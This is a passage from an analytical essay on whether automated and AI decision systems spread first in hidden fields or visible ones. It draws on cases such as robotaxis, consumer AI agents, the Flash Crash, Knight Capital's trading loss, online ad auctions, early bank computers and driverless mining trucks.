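The best reply to the ease explanation is that the cost of an error depends on scrutiny. An organisation automatically pays for its own losses, but it pays for harm to other people only if someone forces it to. Suppose that a mistake costs the operator $20 and does $980 of damage to a stranger. If a court or regulator always makes the operator compensate the stranger, the direct cost is $1,000, and automation in the hidden field has to wait until the error rate falls to 0.20%. If nobody ever does, the direct cost is $20, and automation can begin at an error rate of 9.5%, about five and a half years earlier, even though the task, the software and the chance of publicity are the same.

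Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence partly supports this reply. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that regulation often enforces the limits on speed in dangerous work, citing the American medical device regulator and the European Union's AI Act. In their newsletter, they named malpractice liability and professional codes among the things that stop doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. These are all forms of scrutiny. If medicine automates slowly because doctors answer for their mistakes, it fits both explanations.

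In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson considered whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan's response, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), says that he accepted their view of jobs but was more worried about risks such as cyberattacks. They conceded that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Attackers also have little reason to care about damage to their victims, and the same is true, to a lesser degree, of a lawful organisation that never has to answer for the harm it does.

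Even the ease of a task can depend on who has to adapt to the software. Autor and his co-authors cite the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling a machine's environment can make up for its lack of flexibility. A factory does this by fixing where each part goes. Indiana's welfare contractor similarly required electronic records. An organisation can standardise its inputs more easily when the people who supply them cannot refuse.

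The reply that scrutiny makes errors more serious applies only to some errors. A bank whose software pays the wrong supplier may lose the money whether or not a regulator or reporter hears about it, so scrutiny has little effect on that loss. Where scrutiny does add to the consequences of an error, it need not be public, since bank examiners do most of their work confidentially. The reply therefore supports the claim about weak scrutiny better than the claim about low visibility.

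Both accounts predict early automation when hidden work is easy and its errors do little harm, so such cases cannot distinguish between them. A more useful comparison is between a watched field where mistakes do little harm and a hidden field where they badly hurt outsiders but cost the operator almost nothing, with software equally good at both tasks. If organisations are cautious whenever mistakes do serious harm, the watched field should automate first, by about three years on the figures above. If they are cautious only when they have to pay for the mistakes, the hidden field should automate first, by two and a half years.

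A change in liability would help show why. Suppose a regulator began to fine operators of the hidden system for harming outsiders, but kept the fines confidential. If the operators went back to having people approve decisions, scrutiny would have worked by raising the cost of errors, without publicity. If they did so only after a newspaper reported the harm, and they expected no fines or lawsuits, the more likely reason would be the damage to their reputation.

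## The case that visible uses lead

Under the deployment rule, publicity is a drawback, but a company with something new to sell may want as much publicity as it can get. On this view, autonomous systems appear first as products that people can see, try and recommend, and later spread to back offices. The weak-scrutiny claim implies the opposite order, but the best-known AI products of the past four years, chatbots and driverless taxis, seem to support the view that visible uses come first.

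### Results that other people can see

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, brought together decades of research on how new practices spread. Rogers argued that five attributes largely determine how fast people take up an innovation. It spreads faster if it is clearly better than what it replaces (relative advantage), fits people's habits and values (compatibility), is easy to try on a small scale (trialability) and has results that other people can easily see (observability). It spreads more slowly if it is hard to understand (complexity). One of his examples of observability was a weedkiller that farmers in the American Midwest sprayed before weeds came up. It worked, but it caught on slowly because there were no dead weeds for the neighbours to notice.

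Rooftop solar panels are a more recent example. Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham found in 2012 that each extra installation in a Californian postcode raised the probability of another one there by 0.78 percentage points. Neighbours may have talked about the panels as well as seen them, so observability may not explain all of this effect. The wider evidence is weaker. Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein reviewed 75 studies of innovations in 1982 and found that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, but not observability, had the most consistent links to adoption.

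If observability matters, it should favour a chatbot over a program that matches invoices. Anyone can show a friend a chatbot's answer, while the results of invoice matching appear in accounts that few people read. But only potential buyers need to see the results. A finance director can hear at a trade conference how well a competitor's software works, even if neither company's customers know it exists. Rogers was also explaining how fast an innovation spreads once somebody has started using it, not where it starts.

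### Customers who defend the company

Some companies seek publicity for political reasons. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) used the title phrase to mean starting a business that depends heavily on getting the law changed. Their main example was Uber, whose app matched passengers with drivers and set fares by algorithm in cities where taxis usually needed a special licence.

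An earlier draft by Barry and Pollman (2016) describes how the strategy worked. Uber started operating where the law was unclear or against it, and continued when regulators objected. It cut fares, sometimes so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, in order to become "too big to ban". Then it asked its customers for help. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent users there the responsible official's contact details, and hundreds wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. When New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

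With the invented figures from the deployment rule, operators in the hidden field start at an error rate of 9.5%, while those in the watched field wait until it falls to 1.7%. To start as early, an operator in the watched field would need new customers or political support worth about another $9.40 per decision, nearly five times the $2 it saves by removing the person. An established business would struggle to find that much, but a start-up whose investors are paying for growth might manage it.

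Pepper Culpepper, whose research on quiet politics supports the weak-scrutiny claim, has also explained why some companies do well under public scrutiny. Culpepper and Thelen (2019) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that large platform companies such as Amazon and Google have an unspoken alliance with the consumers who depend on them. Politicians hesitate to interfere with a service that voters use every day, often even when the company has made no threats. These firms are good at quiet politics but do not need it, and some would rather fight openly because they expect to win.

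They do not always win. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions turned the argument about Uber into one about tax evasion by its drivers. The country's largest union paid for comic videos on the subject, which drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen conclude that the alliance breaks when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. The alliance also requires customers who can vote where the rules are set. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, had less success than Uber with many city governments because most of its guests lived elsewhere.

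Uber is an unusual case to generalise from. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter examined its disputes in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and found that the disputes did not fit existing models of regulation. Culpepper and Thelen note that the same researchers stressed that Uber controlled the message in the many emails its users sent, so the emails were partly the company's own work.

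Another problem with using Uber as evidence against the weak-scrutiny claim is that its pricing algorithm was much less visible than its cars and app, and no person approved each fare. Customers who wanted cheap rides had little reason to ask regulators to look into the algorithm. Culpepper and Thelen make a similar point about Amazon, whose customers are unlikely to campaign against harsh conditions in its delivery operation because they benefit from the low prices. A popular product can therefore weaken scrutiny of the automated decisions behind it. In such cases the visible use does come first, but partly because few of the people who could demand answers want to do so.

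### Chatbots, taxis and shopping agents

Chatbots spread faster than almost any earlier consumer technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

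Robotaxis have fewer users but much more autonomy. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week. By October it operated in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). This growth is expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. But investors had put $16 billion into Waymo that February, so it can afford to put growth ahead of profit.

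California's figures are the most detailed, because the state's utilities regulator publishes them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Rides in the third quarter as a whole, however, were 3% lower than in the second. Waymo reported 201 collisions for the quarter, or six per million miles, counting any contact however slight.

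Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) described it as able to book, buy and negotiate for its user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from unpublished internal Meta data, that just over 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week.

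OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, the same month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). At first, a personal account needed a subscription starting at $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the agents used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to its $20 subscription, crediting improvements in efficiency. Computing costs thus directly affected the timing of the release.

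Consumers may also adopt agents early because they don't need anyone's permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an employee may need approval from a risk or compliance department to use an agent, while a consumer can start even without considering the risk. But the companies consulted for the report kept customer-facing agents on narrow tasks with strict limits, partly to protect their reputations. Consumers may therefore lead when they choose agents for themselves, but companies have more reason to be careful when they offer agents to the public.

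### How much the software decides

Even a chatbot with a billion users usually operates at the lowest level of autonomy, because it answers a question and a person decides what to do next. Widespread use could still lead to more autonomy later if people come to trust the software. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are consistent with this idea, since experienced programmers turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. But those programmers were supervising a specialised tool, and asking a chatbot for recipes may not make people more willing to let it make payments for them.

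Personal agents do more, but their most consequential actions still tend to need the user's consent. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a television has dropped in price by $300 since the user bought it. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but starts a refund request only once the user approves. It can search and monitor freely, where an error does little harm, but has much less freedom to commit the user's money.

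Personal agents are also less visible than their publicity suggests. Anyone can read about Muse, but outsiders cannot see what it has bought for a particular person or told a landlord. The user will probably notice a bad purchase and may complain publicly, but someone who received a misleading email from the agent might never learn that software wrote it.

Robotaxis are highly autonomous. They steer through traffic without a person approving each manoeuvre, and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo's remote staff help cars that get stuck, but Hubbard counts only about four such stops per 100 rides. The service kept growing while the school bus incidents brought investigations and a recall, so heavy scrutiny is clearly compatible with a high level of autonomy.

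### What came before the public launch

Specialists can use a kind of AI system for years before a consumer version launches. OpenAI began selling software developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, so businesses were putting such models into their own products more than two years before ChatGPT made them famous. Similarly, programmers were letting Claude Code run with automatic approval months before Meta launched Muse. In both cases, the later consumer product brought in far more people.

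Some products now launch for home and office use at the same time, which makes it harder to establish which use came first. When OpenAI extended Dots to cheaper personal subscriptions, it also offered them on its business plans and turned them on by default for large organisations. The same agent might look for a cheaper internet contract in one account and handle a company's correspondence in another. These uses became available at the same time, even though they differ greatly in visibility.

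Waymo also began in private. Google started the project in 2009 and tested its cars on Californian roads for over a year before *The New York Times* revealed them in October 2010. These were trials rather than deployment, because a person sat behind the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, in full public view. The Waymo example therefore withstands both objections, although driverless trucks had by then been hauling ore in remote mines for years.

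It is less clear that visibility helped. Taxis have to use public streets, so Waymo could not have deployed them out of public view. Barry and Pollman counted Google's cars as regulatory entrepreneurship because the business could not succeed unless states changed their laws. But Waymo has been more patient with regulators than Uber was. Its expansion to Sacramento and San Diego, for instance, followed an approval from California's utilities regulator in August 2026. Robotaxis are good evidence that autonomous systems can arrive early under close public scrutiny, which counts against any strict rule that hidden fields go first, but they do not establish that visible fields go first.

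Purchases would be a better test, because consumers and companies both make them and software can handle either kind. If visible uses lead, we would expect shoppers to let agents such as Muse and Dots pay without approval before companies let agents place orders of similar value without approval. The comparison would be fair only if shoppers and companies were equally able to return the goods.

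## Financial trading and online advertising

Software has traded shares and bought advertising for years, whereas personal shopping agents are only a few months old. In both fields, software now makes decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. This speed may be a result of automation as much as a cause of it, since share dealers once worked at the pace of conversation and publishers once sold advertising by contract weeks in advance. Public inattention may also have contributed to the shift to software.

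### Thirty years of pressing the button

Computers carried orders to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) for thirty years before they routinely filled them. In 1976 the exchange introduced DOT, a system that sent small orders to the floor electronically. Its 1984 successor, SuperDOT, accepted orders of up to 2,000 shares. On the floor, a dealer called a specialist ran the market in each stock. By the early 1990s software did much of the processing, but specialists "still had to basically press the button", as the economist Larry Harris recalls in the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

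The technology to automate trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was available, but floor brokers, traders and specialists owned the exchange and favored computers that left their own roles intact. In 1978 the NYSE and its regional rivals linked their markets by teletype, with orders still printed on paper for a specialist to execute. "There's no question we could have done it automated," said Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link, but the NYSE did not want to.

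The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, compared the NYSE with NASDAQ, a competing market, in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). Trading in NASDAQ shares had been highly automated for more than a decade, while people on the floor handled most trading in NYSE shares until October 2006. The public took little interest in how either market filled an order, so inattention cannot explain why NASDAQ automated earlier. Quiet politics delayed automation at the NYSE, because the specialists wanted to keep their jobs.

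Regulators helped end the delay. Under an older rule, other markets generally could not fill an order at a worse price than the NYSE was displaying, even if getting the better price meant waiting for a specialist. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which removed this protection from quotes that needed a person to act on them. The specialists were already vulnerable. They had performed poorly in the crash of 1987, and the SEC Historical Society lists public scrutiny of their firms among the things that later weakened them. As with Indiana's welfare fraud cases, attention to human failings made it easier to replace people with machines.

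Between January 2005 and October 2009, the average time the NYSE took to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Daily trades in its listed shares rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. Traflet and Gruver (2015) argue that high-frequency trading could not exist on its present scale under the old rules. They also point to the switch from fractional to decimal prices, which the SEC ordered in 2000 and which made traditional dealing less profitable.

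### What the software decides

Investors and trading firms use software differently. A fund manager selling a large holding, such as a million shares, still decides what to sell and how much, then chooses an execution algorithm and may give it a price limit, a deadline or a maximum percentage of the market's trading. The software splits the sale into many small orders and determines when and where to send each one.

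In high-frequency trading, a firm's software trades with the firm's own money within fractions of a second and usually tries to end the day holding very little. Suppose a program offers to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.01. If other traders accept both offers, the firm earns a cent. If a related share falls, the program cancels its offer to buy before anyone can sell to it at the old price. The SEC reported that firms using this strategy might cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second. People design the strategy and decide how much money to risk, but no one approves the individual trades. On the ladder of autonomy, the software acts and reports, while staff watch the positions it builds.

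Estimates of these firms' market share are rough because regulators never agreed on a definition. In January 2010 the SEC wrote that estimates for American shares were typically 50% of volume or higher. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) cites figures from the broker Rosenblatt Securities of as much as two-thirds between 2008 and 2011 and about half afterwards. The same service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) put the figure at roughly 55%, compared with about 40% in Europe. In futures markets, automated systems accounted for over half the volume in several major products by 2010, according to the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

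These figures understate automation because they leave out the algorithms that ordinary investors use. The dip after 2011 is poor evidence that publicity reduced automated trading. Rosenblatt estimated that profits had fallen from about a tenth of a penny per share to a twentieth, and people in the industry blamed competition, higher exchange charges and a general fall in trading.

### The Flash Crash

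At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this official account by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC.

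Trading volume was a bad guide to how much selling the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm would try to sell about 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would try to sell about 4,500. But fast traders were soon passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm tried to sell more, even though the fast traders were keeping few of the contracts they bought.

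The futures fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. By 3:08 they were almost back where they had started. Meanwhile, panic had spread to individual shares and funds, and more than 20,000 trades had taken place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

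A person had made the most important choice, which was to use an algorithm that ignored price and time. It completed the sale on 6 May in about 20 minutes. The same company had previously sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, combining manual orders with algorithms that took account of both. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling aggressively as buyers disappeared. The Chicago exchange disputed the official emphasis on the single large sale, which it said was a small part of the trading at the time. The exchange had an interest in the question because the sale took place on its market.

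The public paid attention immediately. In a survey that June, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributors to the day's volatility. Some people called for an outright ban on high-frequency trading.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had a more expensive accident two years later. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes it in detail. In late July 2012 Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to market, because the NYSE was about to launch a new programme for small investors. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

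The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The function had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders without checking whether they had already been filled.

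In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's automated order router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some outsiders overpaid and others got a bargain.

Knight's internal supervision failed in ordinary ways. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in Power Peg, but employees did not generally read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Staff were supposed to notice excessive positions on a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

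The customer orders were small, but the loss came to about $2.2 million per order. The deployment rule treats each mistake separately, but software can repeat a single fault millions of times before anyone stops it, so a field where each decision is tiny can still produce enormous errors. Knight bore the loss without a regulator having to impose it, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent the mistake.

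*Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper the firm had commissioned from independent researchers, had also warned of the danger of letting electronic traders into the market "with insufficient real-time risk management controls". The paper supported an SEC proposal to require such controls.

### Which rules came first

The SEC published that proposal, which became the market access rule, for comment on 26 January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash. Some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as "naked access". The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

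The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and to block those that look mistaken or exceed set limits on credit or capital. Each broker's chief executive must also certify the controls every year. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, citing the Flash Crash as an example of how quickly prices could move. Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, so the rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm.

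Other rules had similarly mixed origins. In June 2010 the SEC listed several measures it had proposed before the crash, including one to identify large traders. That month it also approved trading halts for individual shares (White & Case, *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*). Price bands later replaced those halts (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*).

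| Measure | Proposed | Adopted or approved |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | January 2010, before the Flash Crash | November 2010, before Knight's loss |
| Reporting by large traders | Before the Flash Crash | 2011, before Knight's loss |
| Halts in single shares | After the Flash Crash | June 2010, as a pilot |
| Audit trail of all orders | May 2010, after the Flash Crash | July 2012, before Knight's loss |
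| Price bands for single shares | After the Flash Crash | May 2012, before Knight's loss |
| Standards for exchanges' computer systems | March 2013, after Knight's loss | November 2014 |

Specialists had identified naked access as a danger while the public was paying no attention. But according to the SEC Historical Society, there was no great sense of urgency when Senator Ted Kaufman asked the SEC for a review in August 2009. The crash sped up work that regulators had already begun and led them to add more.

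None of these measures put people back in charge of approving trades. The market access rule requires software to check other software, and the price bands also work automatically. Pressure to go further grew in 2014, when Michael Lewis's bestseller *Flash Boys* accused fast traders of exploiting ordinary investors. The SEC Historical Society describes strong public demands to abolish high-frequency trading, which the SEC resisted. The CFTC proposed its own rules on automated trading in 2015 and dropped them in 2020 (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved markets in normal conditions, though some types might worsen periods of stress.

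### An auction while the page loads

Advertising auctions are even less visible than share trading. When a reader opens a news article, code on the page prompts the publisher's software to fill an advertising space. The software sends a request to one or more exchanges, which pass it to potential bidders with details such as the page, the type of device and an identifier for the visitor. Bidders commonly have about a tenth of a second to answer. The exchange picks the highest bid, the publisher's software compares it with any other offers, and the winning advertisement appears, usually within a second of the click.

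Suppose a shoe shop will pay up to $20 in advertising for each sale. Its software estimates from the visitor's browsing that this person has a 1 in 4,000 chance of buying shoes after seeing the advertisement. Showing it is then worth half a cent, or $5 per thousand views, the unit in which the industry quotes prices. In most of these auctions the winner pays its own bid, so the software bids a little less, at $4 per thousand. A hotel chain bids $3 and a bank $2.50, so the shop wins and pays 0.4 cents.

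Having a person approve that bid would have cost too much even if there had been more time. An employee on $20 an hour who spent five seconds on each bid would cost about 2.8 cents per bid, seven times the price of the ad space. Under the deployment rule, software would save money here even if every choice it made were wrong, unless bad publicity added about 2.4 cents to the cost of each mistake. The low value of these decisions is enough to explain why nobody checks them.

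Ten million misplaced advertisements at 2.4 cents each cost only $240,000, and bad publicity can cost a famous brand that much. In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that JPMorgan Chase had cut the number of websites showing its advertisements from about 400,000 a month to about 5,000, after an advertisement appeared on a site that published hoaxes. Staff checked the sites, but software still bought each space. The bank noticed little change in results. As in trading, publicity led people to set tighter limits on the software while leaving the individual decisions to it.

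### Where the money went

Automated ad buying grew quickly after Google relaunched its advertising exchange with real-time bidding in 2009. The research firm Emarketer estimated that software handled about 45% of American spending on display advertising in 2014 and about 90% by 2022. These figures include deals in which people agree on the price and software only delivers the advertisements, so open auctions account for much less.

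For a decade, even the advertisers buying space through automated auctions had little idea where their money went. In 2020 ISBA, which represents British advertisers, published a study by the accountants PwC that tried to follow spending by 15 large advertisers. Publishers received 51% of it. Most of the rest went on fees, but PwC could not account for 15% of the spending. It could trace only 12% of the advertisements in its data from advertiser to publisher.

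A second ISBA study in 2023 found that publishers were getting 65% of advertisers' spending and that only 3% was missing, although better data may account for some of the difference from the first study. The same year, the Association of National Advertisers in the United States reported that the average campaign it examined ran on 44,000 websites, and that about 15% of the money went to sites that existed mainly to carry advertising. Advertisers' own scrutiny seems to have exposed a lot of waste, but only after automated buying had become normal.

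Advertisers have since handed over more decisions to software. Google's Performance Max, opened to all advertisers in 2021, takes a budget, a goal and some pictures and text, then chooses the audience, the bids and where the advertisements appear. Meta sells a similar service called Advantage+. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that spending through Meta's fully automated advertising tools had passed $60 billion a year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that, by the end of 2026, Meta wanted to let businesses supply only a product image and a budget and have AI make the advertisement as well.

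Software chooses audiences and writes slogans more cheaply than a marketing department, and Google and Meta profit when advertisers spend more through it. Speed does not explain why these tasks were automated, since a marketing department has weeks to do them. Google initially told advertisers little about where their Performance Max money went, so automation itself reduced what they could see.

Courts took up online advertising later than auditors did. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the exchanges that run advertising auctions and for the software publishers use to sell space. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its exchange, and the two sides finished arguing about remedies that November. The case dealt with who controls the auctions and what they charge, and did not address whether a person should approve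 the sales.

### Speed, cheap decisions and neglect

The need for speed explains why people did not return to this work much better than it explains why they left. In 2005 an investor could wait ten seconds for the NYSE to fill an order. Milliseconds became important once competitors had computers that could react that fast. Advertising has a tight deadline because exchanges sell each visit separately while the page loads, which made sense only once software could do the selling.

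Ease of automation fits the early history better than weak scrutiny does. Prices and web pages were already digital, each decision was worth very little, and results came back quickly, though advertisers learned more about clicks than about where their money had gone. But ease did not determine when automation was adopted, since the NYSE had the technology for decades before its owners lost the power to resist it.

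Regulators pushed the NYSE towards automation, and software came to make nearly all the individual decisions in both trading and advertising. If weak scrutiny had driven automation, we would expect regulation to have held trading back relative to advertising. Weak scrutiny seems to have had more effect on safeguards. Five months after the Flash Crash, regulators published a 104-page account of it, using records that identified the accounts behind each futures trade. PwC could not trace most of the advertisements in its sample at all. Advertisers did set budgets that capped their software's spending, a kind of control Knight lacked, but those budgets protected only the advertisers' own money.

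Automated systems were well established in both fields before many people noticed them, so neither field shows what an early outcry would have done. The nearest case is the crash of October 1987, when software carried orders but specialists still filled them. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reported at the time that the NYSE had asked its members to stop using SuperDOT for index arbitrage (trading baskets of shares against futures) until further notice. The exchange could switch off part of the system because people on the floor could still do the work by hand. By the end of the century, SuperDOT handled 90% of the exchange's volume.

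## The same kind of automation in seen and unseen places

Share trading and online advertising differ in too many ways for their histories to isolate the effect of visibility. Banking, road transport, railways and health care each allow a closer comparison, between similar machines used in two places, only one of which the public can see. In banking, road transport and health care, the less visible use came first by more than seven years. On the railways, the order depends on which freight line is counted. Each pair also differs in some other way that could explain the order.

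### Cheques and cash

In 1950 Bank of America, then the world's largest bank, was gaining 23,000 current accounts a month. An experienced bookkeeper could update about 245 accounts an hour, and branches had to close by 2 p.m. to finish the day's paperwork. The bank hired SRI, a Californian research institute, to design a bookkeeping computer called ERMA, and the work was confidential, according to SRI's *Banking automation*. SRI persuaded the bank to number its accounts and print the numbers on its cheques in magnetic ink, so that both people and machines could read them. General Electric delivered the first production system in September 1959. By 1966 ERMA was handling more than 750 million cheques a year for all but 21 of the bank's 900 branches. According to Pantelidou's *ERMA*, the system replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, most of them women.

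Cash machines arrived nearly eight years after ERMA. On 27 June 1967 the deputy chairman of Barclays unveiled one at a branch in Enfield, north London, and a television comedian made the first withdrawal in front of a crowd. The bank started with six machines and then ordered 50 more, according to Barclays' *From the archives* (2017). Guinness World Records' *1967* estimates that there were about 3 million cash machines worldwide by 2015.

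ERMA was hard to see, but it was no secret once it was running. Spicer (2023) recounts in *ERMA Can Do It!* that General Electric had its spokesman, future president Ronald Reagan, introduce the system to the world. A bank that feared criticism of its computers would hardly have agreed to that, so the earlier confidentiality probably had more to do with competitors.

The main confounder is that a cash machine has to identify a stranger in the street. Batiz-Lazo and Reid (2008), in *Evidence from the Patent Record on the Development of Cash Dispensing Technology*, found that this problem was central to the early designs. Barclays' machine required a personal number and a special cheque treated with mildly radioactive carbon-14. Midland Bank was paying for its own design, and in March 1967 its staff and the National Physical Laboratory showed that they could forge the card quite easily. Engineers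 also had to keep rain and sea air out of the electronics. ERMA had neither problem, because it sat indoors and dealt only with paper that the bank already held.

Mistakes were also easier to correct in the back office. ERMA made roughly one error per 100,000 cheques, which would have been about 7,500 a year at its 1966 volume, but the bank could fix an account more easily than it could recover stolen banknotes.

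The two machines also met different needs. Bank of America was running out of hours to process cheques, while British banks became interested in cash machines because, from 1964, their staff and unions were reluctant to continue Saturday work. A public machine also needs willing customers. A New York bank tried one that accepted deposits in 1961, two years after ERMA, and withdrew it within six months because customers disliked it. Back-office machines like ERMA have the advantage that customers don't have to be persuaded to use them, but this has nothing to do with avoiding regulators or newspapers.

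### Trucks and taxis

Few people outside mining companies will ever see a driverless mining truck. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, began testing them at a Chilean copper mine in 2005 and put them into commercial service there in January 2008, according to Komatsu's *Autonomous Haulage System*. Later that year the mining company Rio Tinto started using them for iron ore in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. It controls them from Perth, roughly 1,500 km away (Robotics and Automation News, 2018).

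Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, almost thirteen years after the Chilean trucks (Waymo, 2020). *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (Bloomberg News, 2020) reports that a few hundred selected customers had been riding without a safety driver since the summer of 2019, after agreeing not to discuss their experiences publicly. Other drivers could see the empty front seat, but Waymo evidently preferred to learn from its first passengers in private. This is some evidence that publicity affects when and how a company launches, although the private phase delayed the public service by little more than a year.

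Control over the surroundings explains the rest of the gap much better. A mine owner decides who may enter, trains them, lays out the roads and can stop every truck at once, while a taxi company has to cope with whatever it finds in the street. As Herbert Simon's point about controlled environments suggests, this control would give mines a long lead even if the public visited them every day.

Mining companies also had good reasons to remove drivers. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, lists safety among the main ones, because haul roads combine huge vehicles, blind spots and tired people. Singh cites a simulation, based on American accident records, in which the probability of a collision during a morning shift fell from 0.209 with human drivers to 0.017 with a fully driverless fleet. The result depends on assumptions about how rarely the trucks fail, and nobody has confirmed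 it in the field. Komatsu says its system also cuts the unit cost of loading and hauling by more than 15%.

The thirteen-year lead looks much smaller when measured by fleet size. At the end of 2017, ten years after the first commercial service, just over 100 Komatsu trucks were driving themselves. Mines worldwide had 2,080 self-driving trucks from all makers in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later, according to Mining Technology. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). So mines reached nearly 4,000 vehicles only about a year before Waymo alone did, and including Waymo's Chinese rivals would shorten or reverse the gap.

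Mines get very little public attention, yet they bought only about ten driverless Komatsu trucks a year in the first decade. That slow start is hard to explain if low visibility made the trucks easy to introduce. China accounted for 87% of the recent surge worldwide, as its fleet grew from 562 to 2,090 trucks in the year to July 2025. Chinese mines were no harder to see into in 2025 than in 2024, so something else must have caused the growth, perhaps cheaper trucks or government policy.

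### Trains with passengers and trains with ore

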